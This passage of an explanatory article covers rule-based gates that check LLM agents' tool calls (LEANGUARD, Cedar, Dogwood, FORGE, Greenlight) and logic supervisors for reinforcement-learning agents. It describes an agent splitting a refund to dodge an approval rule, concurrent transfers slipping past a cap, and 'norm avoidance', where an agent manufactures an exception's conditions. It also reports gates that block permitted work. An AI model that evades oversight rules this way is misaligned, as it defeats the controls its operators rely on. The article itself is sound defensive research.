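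A reviewer can therefore use the remaining 5.6% to 6.5% to look for missing rules, but it is not a rate of false approvals. The judge may miss violations or report ones that didn't happen, and it is the largest of the five models tested, so some of the episodes it graded were its own. The decline from 9.7% is better evidence, because the judge worked from the written policy rather than the encoded rules and still found fewer violations when LEANGUARD was running.

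### What an agent does with a refusal

A refusal prevents one action but leaves the task unfinished. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

Telling an agent why its action was refused helps somewhat. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents repeated the identical command after 30% of refusals without reasons and 22% of refusals with them. Agents given reasons were also more likely to meet the missing requirement and then get the command accepted, which happened for 48 of 526 refused actions, compared with 34 of 620 without reasons. These rates look low partly because many refusals left the agent nothing to fix. Of the 1,613 refusals that came from the rules, 344 concerned actions that the agent had already completed or that the policy ruled out entirely.

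Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, found that naming the fault in a plan, as most gates do, helped a model much less than also listing the commands it could use. The model had to win 50 text adventure games by writing short plans, which a program checked. With four attempts per game, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 14 games when it received only the error message. It won 18 when it also learned which command had failed and where. When the program added a list of commands that were possible at that point, it won 35 or 36, depending on the format. A smaller Llama model went from 8 wins to 29.

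A game offers a dozen possible commands at a time, whereas a booking system accepts far too many to list. Sankar and colleagues therefore built a search for a single acceptable alternative. Given a refused command with details x, it solves this problem:

```
find x' among the candidate edits such that
    EditOK(x, x')   and   D(c with x' in place of x) = allow
```

EditOK defines which edits preserve the customer's intention. The search tries up to 32 candidate edits and returns the first one that Lean can prove acceptable. For example, when an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the search can offer 40 instead if the task allows a smaller amount.

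Only 252 of the 1,613 refusals resulted from wrong details that an edit could fix. The search found a repair for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the repair would have sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and in 18 it would have charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The search ran on the logs afterwards, so the agents never received these repairs. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later issued the repaired command on its own. Agents solved the task in 16 of those cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but the agents that found the repair may also have handled the rest of the conversation better.

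The placement of a message can also matter. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied ordinary tool errors, such as a lost connection. They kept the failed command in the conversation and added a note after it, where the user's next message would appear. The note advised the model to retry, correct the command, or stop and inform the user. On one benchmark, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but a second benchmark showed no measurable gain. Gates need to make a similar distinction in their refusals, between commands that are forbidden and those that can succeed once confirmed.

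Even good feedback comes too late if earlier actions have left no permitted way to finish. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan as a small program with branches, and a verifier checks every path through it before any tool runs. The verifier would reject a cancellation plan that checks the age of the booking but not whether the passenger has already flown, and the agent would then rewrite the plan. A gate still checks each command during the task, and if it refuses one, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan.

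With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, this raised the share of airline tasks completed from 64% to 88% and of retail tasks from 53.5% to 90.4%. Smaller models mostly gained less. Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. He and colleagues report no violations, but they measured violations with the same rules their gate enforces, and corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

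### When refusal costs more than it saves

Reddy and colleagues' first four airline gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it solved five times in a row from 8% to 26%. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) also found in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that rule-based checks maintained or raised task completion on three benchmarks.

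A gate produces such gains only when the agent breaks the rules fairly often. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a gate from the same airline policy. It raised the success rate of a model with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54% but made no difference to one with 35 billion, which rarely violated the policy even without the gate.

The gate must also decide correctly whether to allow an action. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when to act on an earlier instruction. The 35-billion-parameter model did worse with a gate that enforced its own reading of the text than with no help. Zhang and colleagues also note that a gate can block an action but cannot make the agent take one, so it cannot help when the agent forgets to act.

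LEANGUARD's largest losses in task success came from agents not having been granted permissions they needed. Sankar and colleagues let agents in a second benchmark, DTap, read records but not change them. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It stayed at about 75% in telecom, where tasks rarely require changes, but fell from 66.6% to zero in travel and from 86.7% to zero in finance.

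Sankar and colleagues traced 1,918 cases that agents solved without the guard and failed with it. In 992 of them, the guard first stopped the agent from registering a medical patient, which the later steps required. In another 810, it first stopped some other change that the agent had no authority to make, such as a booking or a trade. Only 103 failures were due to missing data or commands whose effects LEANGUARD could not determine. A travel company could enable agents to complete many of the tasks they failed by authorising bookings, but it would then depend on its encoded requirements to stop incorrect bookings.

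## How can a rule depend on what happened earlier?

The shop's manual requires a manager's approval for any refund over $100. An agent can avoid this by splitting a $300 refund into three $100 refunds, none of which needs approval. To prevent this, the shop needs a rule about the running total, which a gate can't check if it processes only the current refund.

Rules about approvals and confidential data also depend on earlier events. A rule may require a manager to approve a share sale before the agent makes it, but the agent's command looks the same whether or not she has approved it. An email to an outside address is harmless if the agent has read only public documents, but it may be a leak if the agent has just opened a confidential file. The reasoner needs a record of earlier events, such as the journal that LEANGUARD keeps, and the rules need a way to refer to that record.

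### Operators for the past

*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A gate decides before an action runs, so it mostly needs operators that look back. Number the events in the history, and let i be the current event and t(i) its time. A and B are statements that can be true or false at each event, and w is a length of time:

```
previous A           A was true at event i-1
once within w A      A was true at some event j ≤ i with t(i) - t(j) ≤ w
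A since within w B   B was true at some event j ≤ i with t(i) - t(j) ≤ w,
                     and A was true at every event after j, up to and including i
```

Suppose a manager approves a sale of 100 shares at 10:00. One rule allows a sale if the manager has *once* approved it within the past hour. Another allows it only if no sale has been completed *since* an approval within the past hour.

| Time | Event | Rule with "once" | Rule with "since" |
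|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Manager approves a sale of 100 shares | | |
| 10:05 | Agent asks to sell 100 shares | Allow | Allow |
| 10:06 | The sale is completed | | |
| 10:10 | Agent asks to sell another 100 shares | Allow | Refuse |
| 11:30 | Agent asks again | Refuse | Refuse |

A rule with "previous" would require the approval to come immediately before the request, so even an unrelated lookup in between would block the sale. *Temporal Forge Overview*, a guide to a modelling tool from Brown University, explains that "previous A" is false at the first event, whatever A is. A rule that permits a payment only if "previously, no payment" holds would therefore refuse a payment that is the first event in the history.

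*Aggregates* turn all the matching events in a window into one number, such as the number of refunds the agent has made in the past hour or their total value. A rule against split refunds could require approval once a customer's refunds over 24 hours, including the current one, total more than $100.

### What Cedar gains by ignoring history

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gate for agents called AgentCore Policy, which it announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). It intercepts every command an agent sends through AWS's gateway. Its rules are in Cedar, the access-control language that AutoCedar also produces. A company can write the rules directly or have a language model translate them from plain English.

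Cedar has no loops and no memory, so its verdict depends only on the current request. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS explains what this restriction makes possible. Cedar's tools can check a whole set of rules over every possible request. Here is a simplified version of one of AWS's examples:

```
permit refund   if tier is Gold and amount < 100
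forbid refund   if tier is Gold or Platinum, and amount < 500
```

In Cedar, "forbid" overrides "permit", so gold customers can never get a refund, even though each rule looks reasonable. The analysis detects this conflict. It also finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, and rules that permit everything. AWS runs these checks when a company attaches rules to its gateway, and rejects the rules if it finds an error.

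The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. For example, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

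These checks work because a request has a fixed set of fields, so a solver can determine in a single query whether the new version permits anything that the old one refused. If rules can refer to the past, the query must also cover every possible sequence of earlier events.

### Dogwood reads the history

In mid-2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about an agent's earlier actions. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's announcement, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, describes the older checks as "stateless by design". According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood evaluates a temporal condition against the event history and adds the result to the request as an extra field. Cedar then makes the decision as usual.

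Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, and AWS says this is why it created Dogwood as a separate language. A company that adds one spending cap to a set of Cedar rules can therefore no longer formally analyze that set. Dogwood may also take longer to decide as the history grows, whereas developers report that Cedar typically decides in under a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

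Dogwood's word for "once" is "formerly". AWS's user guide, *Temporal policies*, illustrates it with a share sale, in simplified form:

```
permit SellShares(stock, shares)
when   formerly within 1h
       ApproveSale.response(same stock, same shares, approved = true)
```

The rule ties the approval to a particular stock and number of shares, so the agent cannot use an approval for 10 shares to sell 1,000. But like the "once" rule above, it allows repeated sales of the same size for an hour. A second guide, *Authoring temporal policies*, shows how "since" can limit an approval to a single use.

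### Three transfers at once

The word "response" in the share rule matters. AgentCore records a *request* when it allows a command, a *response* when the tool succeeds, and an *error* when it refuses the command or the tool fails. Suppose a company caps transfers at $5,000 and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. One version of the cap adds up responses and the other adds up requests, including the current one. InfoQ reports this example from AWS's announcement:

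| Transfer | Total of responses | Total of requests |
|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0, allow | $2,000, allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0, allow | $4,000, allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0, allow | $6,000, refuse |

None of the transfers has finished when the gate checks them, so the first version lets $6,000 through. The two versions differ by one word, and a reviewer who imagines the transfers happening one after another could easily miss the difference.

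Adding up requests can cause false refusals instead. If AgentCore allows a transfer and the bank then rejects it, the request stays in the history and counts toward the cap until it falls outside the window. For payments, wrongly refusing a transfer is usually better than wrongly allowing one.

The same problem affects AWS's pattern for single-use approvals, which permits a transfer if no other transfer has finished since the approval. If the agent sends two transfers at once, neither has finished, so the rule permits both. Just replacing "response" with "request" would not help, because the rule would then count the current request as an earlier transfer and block it. LEANGUARD avoids the problem by recording a reservation before the tool runs.

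A temporal condition in AgentCore can cover at most 24 hours and only events from the same session, so it cannot enforce a limit of two refunds per customer per month. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit of this kind is not a security control against a determined caller. If a company adds or changes a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the open sessions, so running totals return to zero and earlier approvals no longer count.

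InfoQ reports that AWS intends the open-source Dogwood interpreter for testing, not production. A company that wants to run Dogwood outside AgentCore must add trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate.

Some rules require a later action, such as filing a report after a payment. In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić show that what a system can enforce depends on which actions it can cause or suppress. AWS plans to let Dogwood rules state what must eventually happen, but refusing actions will not be enough to enforce those rules.

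### Following information from agent to agent

FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records events as a graph. Each message, command and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow links it to every later event that may depend on it. The graph can therefore show whether a confidential file could have influenced an email, while a list of events in time order can show only that the agent opened the file before it sent the email. The difference matters most when several agents work at once and their events are mixed together. Before an action runs, FORGE turns the part of the graph that leads to it into facts for a set of Datalog rules.

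FORGE's researchers tried an approval rule on a team of agents that search US drug labels for evidence that a type of drug causes a health problem. An agent may query the labels only after a supervisor's approval and on behalf of a user with the right role:

```
Allow(a) :- QueriesLabels(a), Current(e), SentBy(e, "FDAHandler"),
            DependsSameAgent(e, p), Approves(p), HasRole("fda-access").
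```

Here, e is the message that led to the query, and p is an approval that e depends on. DependsSameAgent requires the approval to belong to the same session of the same agent, so an agent cannot rely on an approval given to another. The whole rule is slightly simplified here. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE they made none, and they still reached the correct conclusion in all 15 runs. The agents had to request approval and try again after each refusal, which raised the average time per run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

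Confidential information can pass through many steps, so the rule for tracking it refers to itself:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Suppose one agent reads a confidential price list (e1) and writes a summary (e2), and a second agent uses the summary to draft an email to a supplier (e3). The first rule gives HasSecret(e1). The second rule gives HasSecret(e2) because the summary depends on the price list, and then HasSecret(e3) because the email depends on the summary. The third rule blocks the email. The same three rules would work if the information had passed through twenty agents.

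The graph records any influence that was possible, even if it did not occur. FORGE assumes that a message from a language model depends on everything in the conversation the model received. Once an agent has read the price list, these rules would therefore also stop it from emailing a supplier about lunch in the same conversation. FORGE's own version refuses an email only if untrusted material, such as an outside document, may also have influenced it. Missing arrows are more dangerous than unnecessary ones, because the rules cannot check influence that the graph leaves out. FORGE does not record commands that bypass the software it monitors, such as one that writes data directly to a network connection.

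Datalog allows some of the analysis that is lost in Dogwood. A program can search FORGE's rules for contradictions, redundancies and the conditions under which the rules would block an action. But this search cannot always give a complete answer if the rules refer to themselves.

### FORGE's results in customer service

The latest version of the FORGE paper reports results for three commercial models on τ²-bench. Each model attempted the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it, for 3,936 conversations in total. The agents had the written policy in both conditions.

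| Tasks solved | Airline, no gate | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no gate | Retail, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| **All three models** | **74.7%** | **81.5%** | **86.3%** | **87.4%** |
| All three models, success in all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

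GPT-5.2 had the most room for improvement on the airline tasks and gained the most. Gemini had the best airline score without a gate, but its score fell slightly with one, and the share of airline tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%.

Nearly all of the airline improvement came from tasks on which FORGE blocked something. It did so in 33 of the 150 combinations of a task and a model, and the success rate on a single attempt in those cases rose by 31.1 percentage points. In retail, it blocked something in 72 of 342 combinations, and the success rate in those cases rose by 8.3 points.

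These results do not show how much the history contributed, because the comparison was with having no gate. Some of the retail rules depend on earlier events, such as how a customer originally paid. Many airline rules depend on what the customer says, such as the reason for cancelling or whether they asked to check bags. A customer who lies about the reason could get a cancellation that the policy forbids.

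FORGE was fast enough for live use. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, including communication. Average running time rose by less than 7% and average cost by less than 4%.

### Do these rules need a logic engine?

A programmer could write the same rules in ordinary code. *ToolGuardian* tested this by implementing one policy as rules for an answer set solver, as a Python program and as instructions to a language model. Each version received the same facts about 20 proposed tool uses, 12 with a single action and 8 that combined actions. All three versions judged all 20 correctly.

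The researchers then removed parts of the Python program:

| Python version | Single actions correct | Combinations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Without rules for combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Further simplified | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

Without the rules for combining tools, the program allowed four unsafe combinations. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each tool is acceptable by itself, but together they can send the records to an outside service. The language model got only 15 of the 20 cases right when the researchers removed the detailed rules and the list of risky combinations from its instructions.

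Single permissions did not need a logic engine. Combinations gained the most from explicit rules, but Python handled these rules as well as the solver did. The researchers designed the 20 cases and the rules together, so the perfect scores show that the three programs implement the intended policy but don't show whether the policy would work on new cases.

The methods' results did differ in another test, which involved deciding which tools to let agents use in the first place. With the fullest evidence about each tool, the solver and the language model each rejected 7 of 8 malicious tools and 2 of 8 harmless ones. The Python program rejected all 8 malicious tools but also 5 of the harmless ones. It used risk scores and thresholds where the solver used explicit conditions, so the difference may come from the policy rather than the language it was written in. With somewhat less evidence, all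 three were equally accurate.

The better reason to use a specialised rule language is that people can analyse the rules before they take effect. A Python gate can give the same verdicts as Cedar, but AWS argues that general-purpose languages are too difficult to analyse. Rules that depend on earlier events may lose much of this advantage, and AWS is trying to recover it with its newest product.

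### AWS Greenlight

AWS launched Greenlight in preview in December 2026. In *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, a Chinese version of the launch announcement, AWS calls the service the first of its kind and says it uses automated reasoning to keep agents within set boundaries.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued at the launch that small errors add up. He said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A gate can reduce only the errors that break a rule, so it won't stop an agent from booking a permitted flight on the wrong day.

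Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that the preview of Greenlight refuses access to tools and network addresses by default. A company chooses which connections to allow. It also supplies material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past commands, and a language model drafts rules from this material. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could reach something outside its approved access. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that it looks for risky combinations of access.

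Staff can see which scenarios and recorded commands a change would block before they accept it. Approved rules, which the agent cannot alter, go to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source program for isolating agents. Greenlight can later use records of the agent's activity to propose new rules, which staff approve or reject.

AgentCore Policy already checked commands outside the agent. The industry analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), sees Greenlight's advance in checking the rules themselves. He says that its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and that its solver searches every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. This would restore some of the analysis that Dogwood lacks, but Dickson also notes that some checks end without an answer.

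He lists other limits from AWS's documentation. The analysis assumes tools do what they report, so it does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value misses other spellings. The access check covers only the gateway the company names and does not check whether the agent can reach another one.

AWS plans to add support for teams of agents, which FORGE already covers. Delta Air Lines, an AWS customer, intends to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that is also a customer, wants to check agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reasons for each decision.

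## How have rule reasoners guided learning agents and robots?

A gate can hold a refund until a manager reviews it, but a moving car or robot often cannot wait, because standing still is also an action and may break a rule. A system that checks such machines therefore needs a way to choose when every option is forbidden.

Researchers worked on this problem before agents used language models. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished between machines whose design merely keeps them from unethical outcomes and "explicit" ethical agents, which reason about values or norms. Later that decade the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, a component meant to block any lethal action that broke the laws of war or the robot's rules of engagement. In several later systems, one program learns a task and a separate reasoner handles the rules.

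The learning program is usually trained by trial and error, which is called *reinforcement learning*. The agent observes the current state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number as a reward. Over many attempts, it estimates the total reward it can expect after each action in each state. This estimate is the action's *Q-value*. The agent's *strategy* is how it chooses actions, normally by taking the one with the highest Q-value. Researchers usually call the strategy a "policy", but it is not a written policy.

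### Filtering Pac-Man's moves

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes how Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached a reasoner to an agent that had already learned to play the video game Pac-Man. The more obvious way to teach a learning agent a rule is to deduct points when it breaks the rule. They object that this doesn't guarantee compliance, can't explain why an action complies, and requires new training whenever a rule changes.

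Pac-Man wins by eating all 97 food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts that wander at random. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor enforces a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. Obeying the rule lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370, so training on points alone teaches the agent to break it.

Before each move, a translator turns the state into facts: the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves the walls allow. The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, the logic of duties with exceptions and priorities. Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop, so the encoded rules have to specify when a move counts as eating a ghost. In simplified form:

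```
vegan:                                          =>O  not eat_ghost
north:  scared_ghost, ghost_near_north_cell,
        O(not eat_ghost)                        =>O  not north
```

The second rule is deliberately cautious, because a ghost near the northern cell might move away. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which moves are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them. The agent then takes the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

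The reasoner is replaceable. For their own Pac-Man test, Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with an answer set solver.

### When every move is forbidden

If no permitted move remains, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It tries out each move by assuming that the move is obligatory, and counts how many rules then apply and how many are defeated:

```
score(move) = rules applied - rules defeated
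```

The highest score wins, and the agent's strategy settles ties. The method is inspired by Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian author who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas. Under his principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes precedence.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) work through a state from the supervisor's log. One scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man, and another is just around the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop, and any of these could lead it to eat a ghost. The researchers then added a contrary-to-duty rule, modelled on the gentle murderer paradox, that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still.

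| Move | Rules broken under the ban alone | Rules broken with the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 2 |
| West | 1 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |

With the added rule, the supervisor recommends only stopping. It still treats the ban as broken and saves a report of the state, which the rules' author can use to look for improvements.

### How well filtering worked

In 1,000 games without the supervisor, an agent trained to hunt scared ghosts won 90.9% and ate about 1,740 ghosts. With the supervisor it won 90.7% and ate 43. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mainly because it no longer earned points for ghosts. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions.

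Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man can run out of permitted moves only when it is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one. Nearly all the violations in the log happened between two ghosts. When they limited the ban on eating ghosts to the blue one, the agent ate no blue ghosts and about 790 orange ones in 1,000 games.

An earlier trial revealed a fault that no rule had covered. Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and Pac-Man ate the ghost. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move complied with the encoded rules.

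### What filtering loses

The supervisor checks only the next move. To prevent all violations, the researchers forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. Its strategy still favoured routes through the forbidden cells, and when the supervisor blocked the way, the next best move was sometimes to stop, which could leave Pac-Man stuck until a ghost caught it. The ban also created new dead ends. When the researchers closed off larger areas, which also contained food, Pac-Man could not win.

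In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) describes a self-driving car that follows its planned route until it reaches a private road. The supervisor forbids it to continue, so the car has to turn back, although it would have arrived sooner by taking a legal route from the start. If the road leading to the private road is one-way, turning back is illegal too.

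*Shielding*, a technique from safe reinforcement learning, looks further ahead. A program uses a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings to work out in advance which actions could lead to an unsafe state. The "shield" then blocks those actions while the agent operates. For example, it could keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where two ghosts might trap it. However, someone has to supply the model, and the rules are fixed before the agent starts. Neufeld and colleagues add that the temporal logic used for shields cannot properly express a duty that arises from breaking another duty.

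### Training on the reasoner's verdicts

Neufeld's alternative is to use the reasoner during training. Whenever the agent acts, the reasoner checks the action and supplies a second reward:

```
penalty(state, action) = -1   if the reasoner derives that the action is forbidden
                          0   otherwise
```

The agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for the game's points and one for the penalties. It can add them with suitable weights or give compliance strict priority. Under strict priority, it keeps the actions with the lowest expected penalties and then picks the one with the highest expected points. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies are the most compliant, because doubling every penalty leaves the strategies in the same order. Designers therefore don't have to guess how many points to deduct for a violation.

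Neufeld compared filtering, training and a combination of the two in a small maze with one ghost and in the larger maze with two ghosts. The trained agents in the table used weights. Using strict priority instead gave identical results in the small maze.

| | Small maze: games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Large maze: games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
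|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 442 | 851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Filtering only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Training only | 82.0% | 434 | 142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the small maze, filtering stopped every violation but made the agent play much worse. Training kept the score almost unchanged but left a sixth of the violations. Combining the two avoided both problems, and the only violation was another collision on a power pellet. In the large maze, the three methods performed similarly, and the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts could be due to chance.

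Training also had a weakness in the large maze. The maze has too many states to store separately, so the agent estimated Q-values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. Neufeld then added a rule that permitted eating blue ghosts. The filtered agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones, but the trained agent kept avoiding both because its features did not distinguish colours. With separate features for each colour, the trained agent ate 813 blue ghosts but also 20 orange ones. Strict priority failed differently, with Pac-Man staying at its starting position, where it could not break the rule.

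### Breaking a rule to avoid breaking more

The single penalty of -1 treats all violations alike. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) shows the consequences in a simple game where a merchant collects wood and ore and takes them to market. The first rule is to stay out of areas with bandits, and the second is to negotiate if attacked there, by handing over the goods. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area. Once inside, it has already broken the first rule, so it gets the same penalty whether it fights or negotiates, and the trained merchant fought to keep its goods.

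Neufeld solved this by also counting the rules each action breaks. Fighting breaks two and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant now negotiates.

On a second map, the merchant could avoid one dangerous area only by going through two others. It chose to enter the first area, which reduced the total number of violations. A filter would have blocked this move because a permitted one was available. The choice makes sense if the merchant's forecast is right, but a company may not want an agent that breaks a rule now because it expects that obeying would lead to more violations later.

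Calling a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld also computed the violations in advance for every relevant combination of facts and actions. This computation took 484 milliseconds and reduced the time for 500 training games from 733 to 3 milliseconds. The method works well when few facts matter, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations.

The supervisor's logic cannot handle duties that depend on time. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) addressed these in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* by adapting another technique from safe reinforcement learning to penalise violations. Their case studies cover temporal duties, exceptions and contrary-to-duty rules.

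### Pinocchio and the disputed exception

People may agree on a rule but disagree about its exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, builds on Neufeld's training method to handle such disagreements. Pinocchio represents the agent that pursues rewards, and Jiminy Cricket represents the reasoner that advises it.

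In this system, each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, has its own model of arguments about when a rule applies. Arguments can attack the rule or each other. The reasoner first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then any argument whose attackers have all been defeated by accepted arguments.

Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on the road beside an almost empty car park. Stopping on the road is normally forbidden. The company's model supplies the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the ban. The police model supplies the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the company's argument. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the exception for taxis fails, the ban applies and the taxi receives a penalty.

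After training, the taxi gives compliance strict priority, as in Neufeld's method. Alcaraz illustrates this with invented values for a taxi that has a customer waiting nearby and a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards the first and last options and drives at 50 km/h to the parking space. Alcaraz also proposes a looser version with a margin of tolerance. With a margin of 0.3, the taxi would choose an action with a reward of 15 and 0.2 expected violations over a fully compliant one with a reward of 10.

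Another part of the pipeline learns exceptions to a rule from records of behaviour, so people don't have to write them all by hand, but they must still supply the rule itself. Alcaraz tested this part's accuracy separately, on standard classification datasets.

The taxi test used a grid of 100 cells and three rules, which banned driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. In the basic version, the taxi quickly learned to avoid violations and earned close to the highest reward possible without breaking the rules.

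The operator can remove the parties' models after training, which keeps their private reasoning out of the vehicle. The models can be reconnected to investigate an accident. While they are disconnected, though, no reasoner checks the taxi's actions. Neufeld's results suggest that this is risky, since the agent that relied on training alone in the small maze still ate 142 ghosts.

### Exceptions an agent can create

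An agent can also create the conditions for an exception itself, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. For example, if a taxi may speed when its passenger is late, it could waste time until the passenger is late and then speed. The reasoner would find no violation, so neither filtering nor penalties would discourage this.

Neufeld and colleagues may have seen something similar in Pac-Man. In one variant, the ban on eating ghosts ended for the rest of the game once the agent ate one. The agent broke the ban in 55 of 1,000 games, compared with 43 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games under the ordinary ban. The researchers think the points for later, permitted ghosts led the agent into positions where it could not avoid the first violation. However, the increase is small enough to be due to chance.

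Alcaraz doubts that more careful drafting can prevent norm avoidance, because serious conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computer science. The thesis compares several countermeasures on small artificial problems and presents them as a first step. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees and more complex environments to future work.

### From mazes to robots

These experiments all used games or grids, where the software knows every position exactly. A robot has to estimate the facts from cameras and other sensors. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the supervisor's verdicts would depend on how accurate those estimates are, and that consulting a theorem prover before every action may be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly. Alcaraz suggests that a classifier or a language model could extract facts from images, though this would take more computation.

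## What can an auditor learn from a logical verdict?

After one of Alcaraz's taxis has an accident, reconnecting the parties' models to it helps investigators only if somebody kept the facts the taxi had at the time. An auditor who examines a refused refund or a leaked file weeks later also depends on what the system stored.

### What to keep

A full record of a decision can contain six items. Here they are for the shop's refund rules:

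| Item | In the shop example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The amount is $120, from the order database; the approval log has no entry | Compare them with the original records |
| Rules used | Refunds over the limit need approval; refuse if it is missing | See which rules affected the verdict |
| Derivation | 120 > 100, so needs_approval(r1), so refuse(r1) | Check every step, by hand or with another program |
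| Counterexample | Three refunds of $100, against the claim that nobody gets $300 back without approval | Disprove a general claim with one case |
| Version of the encoded rules | The version with limit = 100 | Apply the rules that were in force that day |
| Source clause | The manual's sentence about refunds over $100 | Judge whether the encoded rule matches it |

Companies can easily forget to record which version of the rules was applied. If the shop raises its limit to $150 in June, the gate's refusal of a $120 refund in May will look like a mistake to anyone who checks it against the current rules.

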